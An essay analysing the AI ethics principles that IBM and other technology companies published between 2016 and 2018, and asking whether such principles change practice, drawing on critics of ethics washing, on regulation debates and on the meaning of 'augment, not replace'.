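# Corporate AI ethics principles and whether they change practice: IBM's purpose, transparency and skills, and their kind

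## What AI companies published between 2016 and 2018

AI principles are public statements of the values a company says will guide how it builds and sells artificial intelligence (AI). Several of the largest commercial developers published their first lists between 2016 and 2018, when few laws dealt specifically with AI. The lists have three to eight items, and most cover some mix of fairness, transparency, safety, privacy and accountability.

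Companies present their lists of AI principles as guides to real decisions about what to build, sell, restrict or refuse. Critics call the lists ethics washing, meaning that a company adopts the appearance of ethical conduct to gain trust or hold off regulation and otherwise carries on as before. They disagree partly about what companies did later and partly about wording, because outsiders can hold a company to very little if it only said it believed in something. IBM's list of January 2017 is a good starting point because it is early and short, with three headings (purpose, transparency and skills), and mixes commitments that an outsider could check with claims that nobody could.

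### IBM's text of January 2017

Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, presented the principles on 17 January 2017 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, TechRepublic reported. IBM published the written version as a blog post of about 600 words, *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*. IBM preferred to call its AI products "cognitive". Rometty told the Davos audience, "We say cognitive, not AI, because we are augmenting intelligence."

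Under "Purpose", IBM wrote that its AI exists "to augment human intelligence", and that it would design its technology, products, services and policies to extend what people can do. Augmentation means that AI improves a person's abilities while the person keeps the task and the responsibility for it, whereas automation means that AI does the task instead. The post does not include the words "not replace", although IBM's leaders used them from the start. According to TechRepublic, Rometty's message at Davos was that AI would aid humans and not replace them. A month later Guru Banavar, IBM's chief science officer for cognitive computing, wrote that developers should intend their technology to "augment human intelligence, not replace it". The post's commitment was weaker than these statements because a company can augment the intelligence of the staff it keeps and still cut the rest.

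In the rest of the purpose paragraph, IBM wrote that its position rested on science as well as principle, and predicted that "Cognitive systems will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency." Instead they would become part of the processes and products by which business and society run, all of which "will and should remain within human control". The prediction about consciousness is odd in a list of ethical commitments, because a company cannot keep or break a prediction. IBM offered no evidence and defined neither "consciousness" nor "independent agency", so it is hard to know what would count against it. "Will and should" also combines a prediction with a norm, and neither specifies what IBM would do if a customer asked for a system that ran with very little human control. Kuo's *An Insight, An Idea with Ginni Rometty*, the World Economic Forum's write-up of Rometty's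 interview the next day, turned the prediction into an intention not to create self-aware or conscious systems, which would have been a stronger commitment than IBM had put in writing.

Under "Transparency", IBM said it would "make clear" when, and for what purposes, it was using AI in the products it developed and deployed. It would also make clear "the major sources of data and expertise" behind a system's output and the methods IBM had used to train it. These sources include training data, the examples from which developers build a machine-learning system. The third item, that clients own their business models and intellectual property, is a commercial assurance and has little to do with how open an AI system is. The data clause is the most concrete sentence in the post, but it lets IBM decide which sources are "major". IBM also did not specify whether it would make all this clear to the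 hospital that buys a system, the patient whose scan it reads, or the public. In the interview, by Kuo's account, Rometty said that IBM would also disclose who had trained its systems.

Under "Skills", IBM pledged to "work to help" students, workers and citizens learn to use cognitive systems safely and effectively, and to do "the new kinds of work and jobs that will emerge". It gave no number of people, budget or date. IBM also assumed that the new jobs would come. Banavar renamed this principle "Opportunity" and applied the duty to AI developers in general. Rometty interpreted it differently at Davos, where she said that companies should build AI platforms with people who work in the industry concerned, such as doctors, teachers or underwriters.

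### Watson, and why IBM needed trust

IBM's flagship was Watson, which had become famous for beating two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. By 2017 IBM was selling it as a platform for all kinds of business uses, and Kuo mentions weather prediction, expert systems for financial firms and, above all, cancer care. IBM's CEO, Ginni Rometty, expected Watson to reach a billion people that year through IBM and its partners. *Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era*, an IBM staff blog post, described the company as partway through a change from systems, software and services to "Cognitive Solutions and Cloud Platform", with over 40 percent of revenue already coming from the new lines. AI was central to Rometty's attempt to get IBM growing again, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017).

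Buyers such as hospitals and banks had reasons to hesitate. To get much out of Watson, they had to combine it with their own records and decades of know-how, and IBM was also selling to their competitors. Rometty said in the interview that IBM would not repurpose one company's data to help a competitor. The buyers' own professionals also had to be willing to act on Watson's output. Rometty conceded that doctors had resisted at first. She said that people "don't want a black box", and that Watson gave its confidence as a percentage and named the sources behind a diagnosis. Banavar argued that customers had to trust AI before they would adopt it, and that adoption was the only path to business success.

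IBM was also making ambitious claims to customers about Watson. In the same interview, Rometty said that by the end of 2017 Watson would have identified what causes 80% of the world's cancers. IBM was then rolling out its oncology adviser in India, China, Thailand, Finland and the Netherlands. A hospital considering the system would want to know where its oncology training came from.

IBM's need for its customers' trust explains why a clause about clients' intellectual property sits under a heading about transparency. It also suggests that IBM was writing mainly for the people who sign contracts. This doesn't show that IBM was insincere, since a company can need its customers' trust and also mean what it says.

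### The other lists

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published a list in an essay in June 2016, half a year before IBM. The essay came out through Future Tense, a partnership between Arizona State University, the think tank New America and the magazine *Slate* (ASU Now, 2016). MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence* gives its six points: AI must assist humanity, be transparent, gain efficiency without destroying people's dignity, protect privacy, allow humans to undo unintended harm, and guard against bias. Nadella offered these as goals for industry and society to debate, without binding anyone to them, and added that the technology industry "should not dictate the values and virtues of this future". He told Quartz that he wanted to ask of any Microsoft product what it augmented, but that he did not want to think of this as keeping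 a score card.

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI, a non-profit for developing best practices. According to DeepMind (2016), the researchers behind it gathered for the announcement at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. Each company took one of ten board seats, and the founders said the partnership did not intend to lobby governments. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, judged that it aimed at least in part to calm public fears about AI. Most of the Partnership on AI's eight *Tenets* are mild commitments to listen, educate and cooperate. In a stronger sub-clause, members oppose the development and use of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights.

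DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, opened an ethics research unit on 3 October 2017. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, started from the premise that all AI applications should stay under "meaningful human control". The unit's five principles, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google’s DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017), were social and environmental benefit, rigour, openness (including about who pays), a diversity of voices and attention to public opinion. They are mostly rules for doing research and cover much less of what DeepMind would build or sell. Later that month, the chip maker Intel published principles for public policy, which included support for adding skills to the workforce.

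The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade group that represents IBM, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple among others, published its principles on 24 October, a week after Intel. Unlike the other documents, ITI's also told governments what to do. According to Inside Privacy's summary, industry accepted a duty to reduce harmful bias, design safe systems and prevent misuse, while lawmakers should fund research, protect intellectual property and limit regulation to avoid holding back the industry's growth. The companies hoped that a show of self-policing would help stave off regulation, according to Axios' *Tech companies pledge to use artificial intelligence responsibly*. The ITI document gives critics who allege ethics-washing more evidence than any of the others, since it combines a pledge with a request for light regulation.

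Microsoft turned Nadella's talking points into company principles on 17 January 2018. *The Future Computed* (Smith and Shum, 2018), a blog post by the company's president and its head of AI research, named six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. The post introduced a book with the same title, which makes Microsoft's version distinctive by describing how AI can go wrong (Microsoft, 2018). In one example, a system correctly predicts that an applicant has a 70 percent likelihood of defaulting on a loan. Loan officers use the prediction unfairly when they read it as "bad credit risk" and turn down everyone with that score, although nearly a third of those people would have repaid. In another, a hospital system learned that pneumonia patients with asthma die less often than others and might have advised against admitting them.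 These patients died less often because doctors treated them faster. Microsoft also described an internal committee, AETHER (AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research), in which senior leaders would set policy and respond to particular cases. Like ITI, Microsoft argued that agreement on principles should come before new laws.

Google published its AI principles on 7 June 2018, after months of controversy over Project Maven, its work for the Pentagon on analysing drone footage (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). It called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", which was among the most direct claims to affect practice that any company made in these years. The seven objectives were that AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety,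 be accountable to people, incorporate privacy design, uphold scientific excellence, and be available for uses that fit the other principles.

Then came something the other companies' lists lacked, a section on applications that Google "will not pursue". It had four entries:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people
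- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies meant for ends that break widely accepted rules of international law or human rights

Google qualified each entry in its list of AI applications it would not pursue. The entry on overall harm is closer to a weighing exercise than a ban, because Google said it would proceed where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed a material risk. The surveillance entry depends on norms that Google did not specify. The weapons entry is the firmest, but Google said it would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

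The German business-software company SAP was the last to publish, on 18 September 2018, with seven principles and a panel of outsiders. SAP (2018) said that it was the first European technology company to create such a panel, and that the panel would ensure the adoption of the principles. The first five members included a theologian, Peter Dabrock, and an information scientist, Helen Nissenbaum. Nine senior SAP leaders drew up the principles, which cover familiar subjects such as bias, privacy and quality. The seventh is unusual because it is largely a list of open questions, such as how society may need to change economic redistribution and which uses of AI in security are permissible.

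### IBM's second version

IBM rewrote its list in 2018 as the *Principles for Trust and Transparency*. The list again has three headings, but they now cover using AI to augment human intelligence, clients' ownership of their data and insights, and making new technology transparent and explainable. IBM used the same language in its corporate responsibility report for 2017, and the three headings were still on its website, nearly word for word, in 2026.

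IBM's written text now included "not replace", which had already appeared in its speeches. Skills no longer had a separate heading and became part of purpose. In 2017 IBM had undertaken to help "students, workers and citizens", but it now said that it was investing in initiatives to help the global workforce gain skills. Under that sentence it listed policy positions. It opposed taxing automation, and it encouraged governments to align education with the skills employers want, support businesses that retrain staff, and get individuals to invest in their own skills. IBM now seemed to be leaving some of the work it had taken on in 2017 to governments and the workers themselves.

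Client data, by contrast, went from the last item under transparency to a separate principle and by far the longest part of the document, with passages on encryption, government requests for data and cross-border data flows. In its firmest language, IBM says it will not use client data without the client's agreement and does not put backdoors in its products for any government agency. These commitments to customers address the worry about competitors that Rometty had dealt with at Davos.

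IBM added explainability and bias to the transparency principle. It wrote that AI must be explainable if people are to use it in important decisions, and that companies must be clear about what went into an algorithm's recommendations. On bias, which the 2017 text had not mentioned, IBM said that nobody could eliminate it fully, that every company advancing AI had an obligation to address it, and that IBM continually tested its own systems for this reason. IBM kept the clauses on the major sources of data and on training methods unchanged. It removed the forecast about consciousness and the sentence about human control.

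### Beliefs, promises and refusals

The verbs in these documents are a better guide to what a company committed itself to than the headings are. The sentences take roughly four forms.

| Form | IBM, January 2017 | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of belief | AI will not realistically become conscious | Microsoft: AI systems should treat all people fairly |
| Promise to act | Help students, workers and citizens gain skills | Google: test AI in constrained environments "in appropriate cases" |
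| Promise to disclose | Say when AI is in use, its major data sources and how IBM trained it | SAP: tell customers what a system can do and where its limits lie |
| Promise not to build | None | Google: no weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people |

Statements of belief are very common and commit a company to almost nothing. All six of Microsoft's principles have AI systems or "the people who design and deploy" them as their subject, followed by "should" or "must". Microsoft's own commitments appear in the accompanying explanations, such as a promise to keep investing in research on privacy technology. Promises to act are also common, but companies tended to weaken them with their choice of verb. Google "will seek to avoid" unjust impacts, SAP will "endeavor to prevent" inappropriate use, and IBM will "work to help", a promise that almost any effort would keep.

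Promises to disclose are rarer and much easier to check, since readers can see whether IBM told people where Watson's training data came from. Refusals are the rarest. IBM's 2017 text has none, so no product IBM built or sold could have violated it outright. The 2018 version has two, on client data and backdoors, but they concern how IBM treats its customers and do not rule out any kind of AI system.

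### How alike the lists were

The fullest comparison is de Laat's *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (2021), which uses "responsible AI" to mean AI that is fair, transparent, secure, accountable, protective of privacy and beneficial to humanity. De Laat looked for companies that build AI themselves and had publicly committed to principles, and found 24. Five of them, including Amazon, Apple and Facebook, had done so only by joining the Partnership on AI. The other 19 had written their own principles, which he sorted by theme.

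| Theme | Companies out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Fairness, justice | 19 |
| Transparency, explainability | 18 |
| Security, safety | 17 |
| Privacy | 13 |
| Responsibility, accountability | 13 |
| Broader principles (human control, human rights, benefit to society and others) | 16 |

All but three of the companies covered at least four of the five specific themes. The sample is limited because de Laat searched only in English and left out Chinese companies. He found the companies mainly through a survey by Jobin and colleagues, which covered organisations of every kind, and he remarked that declarations by governments and other bodies vastly outnumber those by companies.

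Some of the similarity between the companies' principles developed over time. De Laat finds all five themes in IBM's documents, but he used the versions available around 2021. The January 2017 text has a principle on transparency and a line about protecting clients' data, but nothing on fairness or accountability, and the word "securely" appears only in the clause about skills. The distinctive parts of IBM's first list mostly fall outside the common core. De Laat places augmentation and client control of data under broader principles, and he has no column for skills. Few companies in the group explicitly refuse any uses of AI. De Laat's summary lists such refusals for Google, Element AI (no offensive weapons for the military or police) and the games company Unity (no manipulation of users).

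De Laat warned that the companies' shared vocabulary leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and they differed on what transparency required. Microsoft took it to mean that people should be able to understand how a system reached a decision about them, and argued that publishing the algorithm would rarely achieve this. Google had no heading for transparency but offered "relevant explanations" under accountability. SAP meant telling customers about a system's inputs, purpose and limitations. Microsoft also recommended providing information about training data where AI helps to make consequential decisions about people, but it presented this as a way to promote safety and did not commit to providing the information itself. Of these four companies, only IBM promised outright to name the major sources of data behind its systems.

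## What it would mean for a principle to change practice

Companies that want to show their AI principles matter tend to point to a new committee or job title, while critics tend to point to a product. The two sides can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether anything has changed, because they are looking at different parts of the company.

### Four levels of change

Principles could alter the organisation itself, its procedures, its product decisions, or what happens to the people affected.

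| Level | What changes | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The company creates a board, team or post | IBM's AI Ethics Board | Whether the board can stop anything |
| Procedure | The company requires a review, document or tool | A fact sheet on the data and tests behind each AI service | Whether a bad answer has consequences |
| Product decision | The company builds, sells, changes, restricts, refuses or withdraws something | A supplier turns down a police contract | Whether a competitor takes the contract |
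| Result | People fare better or worse | Fewer reliable borrowers lose a loan | Whether the company's decision was the cause |

Outsiders can see a fair amount of how a company organises its ethics work and what procedures it adopts, but much less of whether these change its projects. De Laat found that eight of the 24 companies he studied had set up an ethics committee, an outside advisory group or both by early 2021. Google, Microsoft and IBM had also published a lot of training material, along with free software for detecting bias and explaining a system's outputs. He could not tell whether any company had redirected or halted a project for ethical reasons, because companies publish their rules and procedures but no detailed evaluations of them. He thought finding out would require researchers with independent access to staff and committee members.

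A company can change at one level but not at another. It may refuse to sell a system to a police force, for example, but the result stays the same because a competitor sells the force an identical one. Organisational sociologists call a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily work "decoupling". A company with a busy ethics board and an unchanged product range would be a likely case. Decoupling can happen without bad faith, since the people who write the policy may hardly ever meet those who close the sales.

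Ethics washing adds a motive. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation", an easy option for companies and governments that did not want binding rules. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, describe ethics washing as treating ethics as a reputational asset when it should be a binding constraint. On OpenAI's website, they found that 16 of 424 articles used any form of the word "ethics", while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Such counts measure how a company talks, which may not match how it behaves.

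Comparing a company's policies with its product decisions is enough to establish decoupling. Ethics washing also requires evidence of what the company was trying to achieve, such as internal documents or a pledge that arrives together with a request for light regulation, as the trade group ITI's did. De Laat uses a stricter definition, in which "mere" ethics washing is activity that yields nothing of value and aims to keep regulation away. He clears Google, Microsoft and IBM because their software tools are useful. That seems fair as a judgment of procedure, but a free toolkit for detecting bias is not evidence that IBM ever turned down a sale.

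### Three tests for giving a principle the credit

When a company refuses or withdraws a product, it often cites its principles. Three tests help to decide whether to believe it.

For a principle to change practice, it has to come before the change. De Laat writes that Google began its drone work for the Pentagon in spite of its AI principles, but Google published them only after the controversy over that work. The principles therefore can't explain the protests, and Google didn't break them by signing the contract.

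The decision also has to hurt the company's business, for example by losing revenue or a customer or delaying a launch. A company that turns down work it never wanted would have done so without the principle. Some decisions that don't hurt the business may also follow from a principle, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

Finally, the principle has to explain the decision at least as well as law, bad publicity or weak sales do. Publicity is the hardest to separate from principle, because protesters often use a company's own words against it. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI. Thousands of employees called for the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, arguing that her views did not fit Google's stated values. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after forming it. The employees might well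 have protested without published values, but they would have had a weaker case. When staff or critics quote a principle and the company then gives in on that point, the principle is part of the explanation. How large a part depends on whether the same pressure would have succeeded without it.

These tests are strict, and they miss one kind of effect. If engineers never propose a product because they know a review would reject it, there is no decision to examine. A principle that fails the tests may therefore still have had an effect. Breaches are easier to establish, since one clear case is enough and the company's motives don't matter.

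### What would show that IBM had broken its word

Four clauses from IBM's list are specific enough to try this on, although one of them only just.

In its purpose clause, IBM committed to designing its "technology, products, services and policies" to extend what people can do. Job losses alone would not show a breach, because Rometty said at the launch that AI would make some jobs obsolete, according to WRAL TechWire's *IBM CEO lays out AI development principles* (2017). A clearer breach would be a product that IBM designed and sold to take over a whole task, leaving no person to do it or be responsible for it. IBM's treatment of its own staff matters too, because the clause covers its policies. IBM could still reply that it had promised to augment "human intelligence" in general and had never promised any particular worker a job. Evidence that the clause had influenced a product decision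 would be an automation product that IBM refused or redesigned even though customers were ready to pay for it.

The clause on data sources is the easiest to test. If IBM owes the public an account of each product's major data sources and training methods, selling even one product without it would break the promise. If IBM owes the account only to the paying client, a private document could satisfy the clause and outsiders would never know. The clause mostly calls for a change in procedure. IBM employees proposed a suitable one, a fact sheet that lists an AI service's training data, test data and tests, but de Laat expects companies to leave blanks in such documents wherever they see a trade secret. Disclosure would be the strongest evidence that the principle had changed IBM's practice if it exposed a weakness to buyers or competitors, and weak evidence if the law already required it.

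IBM would break its promise on client data if it trained a system on one bank's records without permission and sold the result to another bank. Evidence of this would probably come from a lawsuit or a leak. If IBM keeps the promise, that is weak evidence that the principle changed its practice, because contracts, data-protection law and the fear of losing clients also give it reasons to do so.

The skills clause is very hard to break, because IBM would have to stop nearly all its training. It is more useful to ask how many people learned something and whether it helped them find or keep work. The tests for credit still apply. A course that IBM was already running in 2016 fails the timing test, and a course that mainly teaches people to use IBM's own products may earn the company more than it costs.

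### The case against principles

The sceptics' argument has four premises:

1. The terms are too vague to rule anything out.
2. No penalty follows a breach.
3. Commercial incentives pull the other way.
4. Published principles weaken the demand for law.

If the claims about vagueness, penalties and incentives are all true, principles are useless because they will rarely change a product decision. Showing that they also do harm requires the claim about law, so someone could agree that principles are useless and still doubt that they do harm.

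Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, defends both conclusions. He calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. He also calls them a "dangerous distraction" because he thinks they take money and attention away from better work, such as auditing AI systems or studying how those systems add to existing oppression. This last argument is weaker than the rest, because auditors need some standard to audit against and a published promise can supply one.

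Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but thinks some critics overreach. By "ethics bashing" she means treating ethics as if it consisted of boards, codes and stakeholder groups. People who do this see moral philosophy as a façade for bad behaviour, a rival to political organising, or ivory-tower talk. She describes moral philosophy as a form of inquiry that helps people compare policies, including self-regulation. This limits the sceptics' conclusion, because lawmakers would still need moral reasoning to decide what to require of companies even if every corporate list were worthless. Munn's title is open to her criticism, although he says he uses "ethics" in the narrow sense of a set of moral principles.

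### Are the terms too vague?

The most careful sceptical argument compares AI with medicine. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) started from a survey by Jobin and colleagues that found at least 84 public and private initiatives with published AI principles. Another review found that many such lists resembled the classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that the resemblance was misleading because AI development lacks four things that help principles work in medicine: a common aim with matching duties, a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

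History and method matter most for how vague a principle is. Mittelstadt calls terms such as "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested, meaning that reasonable people hold conflicting views of what the terms require. People who agree on the word may then not notice that they disagree about what to do.

Different measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a lender assesses two groups of 100 applicants, in which 50 people in group A would default but only 20 in group B. The lender's system flags 50 people in group A as bad risks, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in group B, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80 percent of the flags are correct and the system catches 80 percent of the defaulters. Yet it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 applicants in group A who would have repaid, or 20 percent, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5 percent. As long as the groups default at different rates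 and the system makes mistakes, the lender cannot make all three percentages equal across the groups. A lender that has promised only to be fair has not said which of them it will allow to differ. IBM's own fairness toolkit includes several measures and lets the user choose among them.

Munn draws the darker conclusion that companies can define such terms to fit products and business goals they have already settled on. That is possible, but vague principles can also gain content as people apply them to cases, as they have in medicine. By Mittelstadt's own account, clinicians seldom reason directly from high-level principles and rely more on institutional policies and precedents. The American Medical Association's code of 1847 dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. The code has since become highly detailed, and respect for patients' autonomy has grown.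 Much of the wider change in medical ethics followed scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 came after Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 came after abuses that included the Tuskegee syphilis study.

A company could build up precedents in the same way if its ethics board gave reasons for each decision and followed them in the next case. It could also choose a measure of fairness for each product and publish the choice, as some defenders of ethical guidelines recommend. Publication is mostly missing. When a board keeps its decisions private, its precedents may guide colleagues, but outsiders still have only the vague text. The premise also fits some clauses much better than others. "Major sources of data" is imprecise in borderline cases, but readers can tell without a theory of justice when a company has named no sources.

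### Does anyone penalise a breach?

A doctor who breaks professional rules can lose the licence to practise, and a patient can sue for malpractice. Software developers in most countries need no licence. Their largest professional bodies, the IEEE and the ACM, can do little more than expel a member, who can then carry on working. As a first step towards similar accountability, Mittelstadt proposes licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. Munn gives Google's outside council as an example of toothlessness, since it would have had no power to veto a project even if it had survived.

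Wagner offers six minimum criteria for telling a serious commitment from a superficial one. The company should involve everyone with a stake early and regularly, allow independent outside oversight, explain openly how it reached its decisions, and keep a stable list of standards it can justify. It should not substitute ethics for human rights, and it should say what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. IBM's January 2017 post made no provision for oversight, explaining decisions or conflicts with the law. SAP's panel of outside advisers was a step towards oversight.

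Still, a company can face consequences for a broken promise without any formal sanction. Google's staff have imposed the most visible ones. More than 2,400 of them signed the petition against James, and employee protests also led Google to drop its drone contract with the Pentagon. This kind of enforcement is unreliable. Mittelstadt points out that employees who put the public before the company often suffer badly for it, and that damage to a reputation matters only while people remember the scandal. De Laat recounts that Google fired Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and fired her colleague Margaret Mitchell two months later. Thousands of people protested against Gebru's dismissal.

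Customers have more power when they have a contract with IBM. A bank that discovers IBM has misused its data can sue or leave, so the client-data clause is the best protected of the four. When an IBM system reads a patient's scan, the patient has no comparable contract.

A principle can also change practice through consumer-protection law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a published promise can help to prove the deception. This works for statements specific enough to be false, such as "we do not use your data without your agreement". A regulator could do very little with "AI should be fair". A company therefore takes on more legal risk by making a precise promise than a vague one, which is probably one reason why "seek to" and "work to help" are so common in these lists.

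### Do commercial incentives win?

Medicine also has a patient, whose interests come first, at least in theory. Mittelstadt argues that AI developers have no equivalent. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put another party's interests first, and companies and their employees owe theirs mainly to shareholders. Managers press developers to cut costs and deliver quickly, while consulting the people a system will affect or bringing an ethicist into the team takes time and money. Munn adds that both the industry and the education system that trains its developers largely ignore ethics, so a code aimed at a single product comes too late to matter. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, called corporate ethics efforts "a positive step rather than a fig leaf" in Associated Press' *Real or artificial?*, but conceded that the chief executive decides which suggestions to adopt.

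Incentives sometimes favour a principle. IBM needs its clients' trust, so some openness is good business. That is a reason to expect IBM to keep the promises its clients care about, but hardly any reason to expect it to keep the others. Because the promises clients care about are good business, they will also tend to fail the cost test, even when IBM keeps them faithfully.

Some defenders of principles reply that sceptics overlook how principles shape a profession's culture. Repeating "do no harm" to medical students affects what they notice and which solutions they consider, and makes them ashamed to be seen ignoring it, even if the phrase contains no useful instructions. Doctors once assumed that they knew best, and stating a principle of respect for patients' autonomy helped to change that. Culture in turn affects how well rules work. Where rules require a patient's signed consent, a doctor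 who cares about autonomy will make sure the patient understands the options, while one who does not will just collect the signature. No set of rules can anticipate every case, and shared values help to fill the gaps. On this view, governing AI requires both principles and law.

This is the best argument for principles, because it explains how a vague, unenforced sentence could still matter. It is also hard to check, since a cultural effect would mostly consist of products nobody proposed and shortcuts nobody took. The medical example also supports the sceptics. Medicine changed its culture with the help of licensing, review committees and law. A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites found that a code reduces unethical behaviour only where an organisation embeds it in its culture and enforces it. A company that publishes a list of principles and then stops talking about it should expect very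 little cultural change.

Culture also cannot remove competition. Microsoft, which has published principles, made a point close to the sceptics' argument about incentives when it called for a law on facial recognition. It warned of a "commercial race to the bottom" in which companies would have to choose between social responsibility and market success.

### Do principles weaken the demand for law?

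Wagner gives an example of how talk about ethics can displace legal responsibility. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, yet at a conference a member of its ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the data sharing. Wagner saw a similar confusion in the European Commission's 2018 plan to base non-binding ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He feared that people's existing rights would become "potential" rights, which the Commission would make enforceable only after companies had violated them often enough. Mittelstadt agrees that corporate pledges give policymakers a reason to delay regulation.

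Some companies hoped that a code of conduct could take the place of regulation. SAP recommended a global code for AI in 2018 and described it as a "market-driven alternative to AI-specific regulation". Others changed at least their public position. De Laat found that ten of the 24 companies he studied had issued statements on government regulation by early 2021.

| Company | Position on regulation |
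|---|---|
| Microsoft | New law on facial recognition (from mid-2018) |
| SAP | No new law specific to AI (2018) |
| Intel | New privacy law (October 2018) |
| Amazon | Guidelines for a law on police use of facial recognition (February 2019) |
| Facebook | New rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services (March 2019) |
| IBM | Rules for specific uses, in proportion to their risk (January 2020) |
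| Google | Rules in proportion to risk, with new ones for areas such as self-driving cars (early 2020) |
| Telefónica and Tieto | Acceptance of EU rules for high-risk AI, with room for supervised experiments |
| McKinsey | Early cooperation between companies and regulators, with supervised experiments |

Only SAP told governments that no new AI law was necessary, and it later joined the EU's deliberations. De Laat concludes that corporate principles neither delayed nor softened regulation, because by 2018 or soon after, public pressure had convinced the big American companies that laws were coming. He may be right, but the evidence is weak, because the companies' statements about what they wanted don't show what legislators would have done if nobody had published any principles.

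A company can ask for regulation and still try to keep it mild. Most of the companies wanted rules for particular uses of AI or for privacy, and Microsoft firmly opposed bans. In March 2020, Washington State passed a law on facial recognition with requirements much like those Microsoft had proposed in December 2018. The state senator who wrote the bill also worked for Microsoft. De Laat treats this as an apparent case of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

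IBM does not fit the claim that companies publish principles to avoid law altogether very well. At the launch in January 2017, Rometty said, "There will be regulations and rules", TechRepublic reported. Three years later, again at Davos, she announced the IBM Policy Lab, an in-house think tank, and IBM proposed a framework it called "precision regulation". Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, called government regulation of AI "the next frontier in tech policy regulation" in Route Fifty's *IBM calls for AI standards, regulation* (2020). CIO Dive noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called for AI regulation two days before IBM's announcement, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at Davos that the world should not wait for the technology to mature.

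IBM defined precision regulation in *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition* as policy that targets specific concerns while promoting innovation, protecting consumers and ensuring accountability. Riskier uses would face stricter rules. In *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, the lab's co-directors, Hagemann and Leclerc (2023), propose assigning responsibility for transparency, fairness and security according to who has better control at each stage, from research to daily operation. According to de Laat, IBM also wanted governments to ask standards bodies for international standards. Companies could use certification under those standards as evidence that they had complied with the law. IBM rejected blanket bans on a technology as a response to concerns about particular uses.

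These proposals would suit IBM in some ways. Dividing responsibility by stage would leave part of it with IBM's clients, who run many of the systems it builds, and companies usually have a lot of influence over technical standards. But IBM was asking governments to make transparency and fairness legal duties for high-risk uses. If they did, a regulator could penalise IBM for a failure that its own January 2017 list had left to IBM and its clients to address.

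## The promise to aid people rather than replace them

IBM's purpose principle sounds like a promise about jobs. Whether it is one depends on what AI is meant to augment and what it is meant not to replace, and people have answered both questions differently.

### From Licklider and Engelbart to IBM

IBM's *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023), by a working group of the company's AI Ethics Board, recounts the history of the idea. It mentions the Memex, a machine for indexing information that Vannevar Bush proposed in 1945 but nobody built, and gives most of the credit to J.C.R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart.

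Licklider, an American psychologist, timed his own work and reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, such as looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He proposed that a computer could take over that part while the person set the goals and judged the results. In a 1962 report, Engelbart, whose laboratory later invented the computer mouse, defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem. Neither was mainly concerned with employment.

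Licklider also expected the partnership to end. He thought machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most tasks, and that the partnership might last ten years or 500. Rometty used his word at Davos in 2017, when she called AI "a symbiotic relationship" and said it would "not be man or machine", according to WRAL TechWire. She did not mention a time limit, and IBM's forecast that its systems would never realistically gain independent agency made the partnership look permanent.

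### Three readings and a call centre

"Augment, not replace" can be a promise about how a system works, what tasks a worker does, or how many people have jobs.

On the design reading, a person makes the final decision and is responsible for it. A radiologist might look at a scan, consider the software's output and sign the report. On the task reading, software takes over parts of a job and leaves the worker more capable or free to do better work. Rometty described this when she told CNBC that slow research would go faster and leave people time for what humans do best. On the jobs reading, the number of people employed does not fall. This is probably what most people understand when a chief executive says that AI will not replace them.

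A system can satisfy the design and task readings and still fail the jobs reading. For example, a company might have 100 support agents who each handle 100 calls a week, or 10,000 in total. It buys an AI assistant that finds documents and drafts answers, and each agent can now handle 125 calls. The agents still talk to the customers and decide what to tell them. But if customers still make 10,000 calls a week, the company needs only 80 agents (10,000 ÷ 125), so the assistant has replaced 20 workers even though it augments everyone who uses it.

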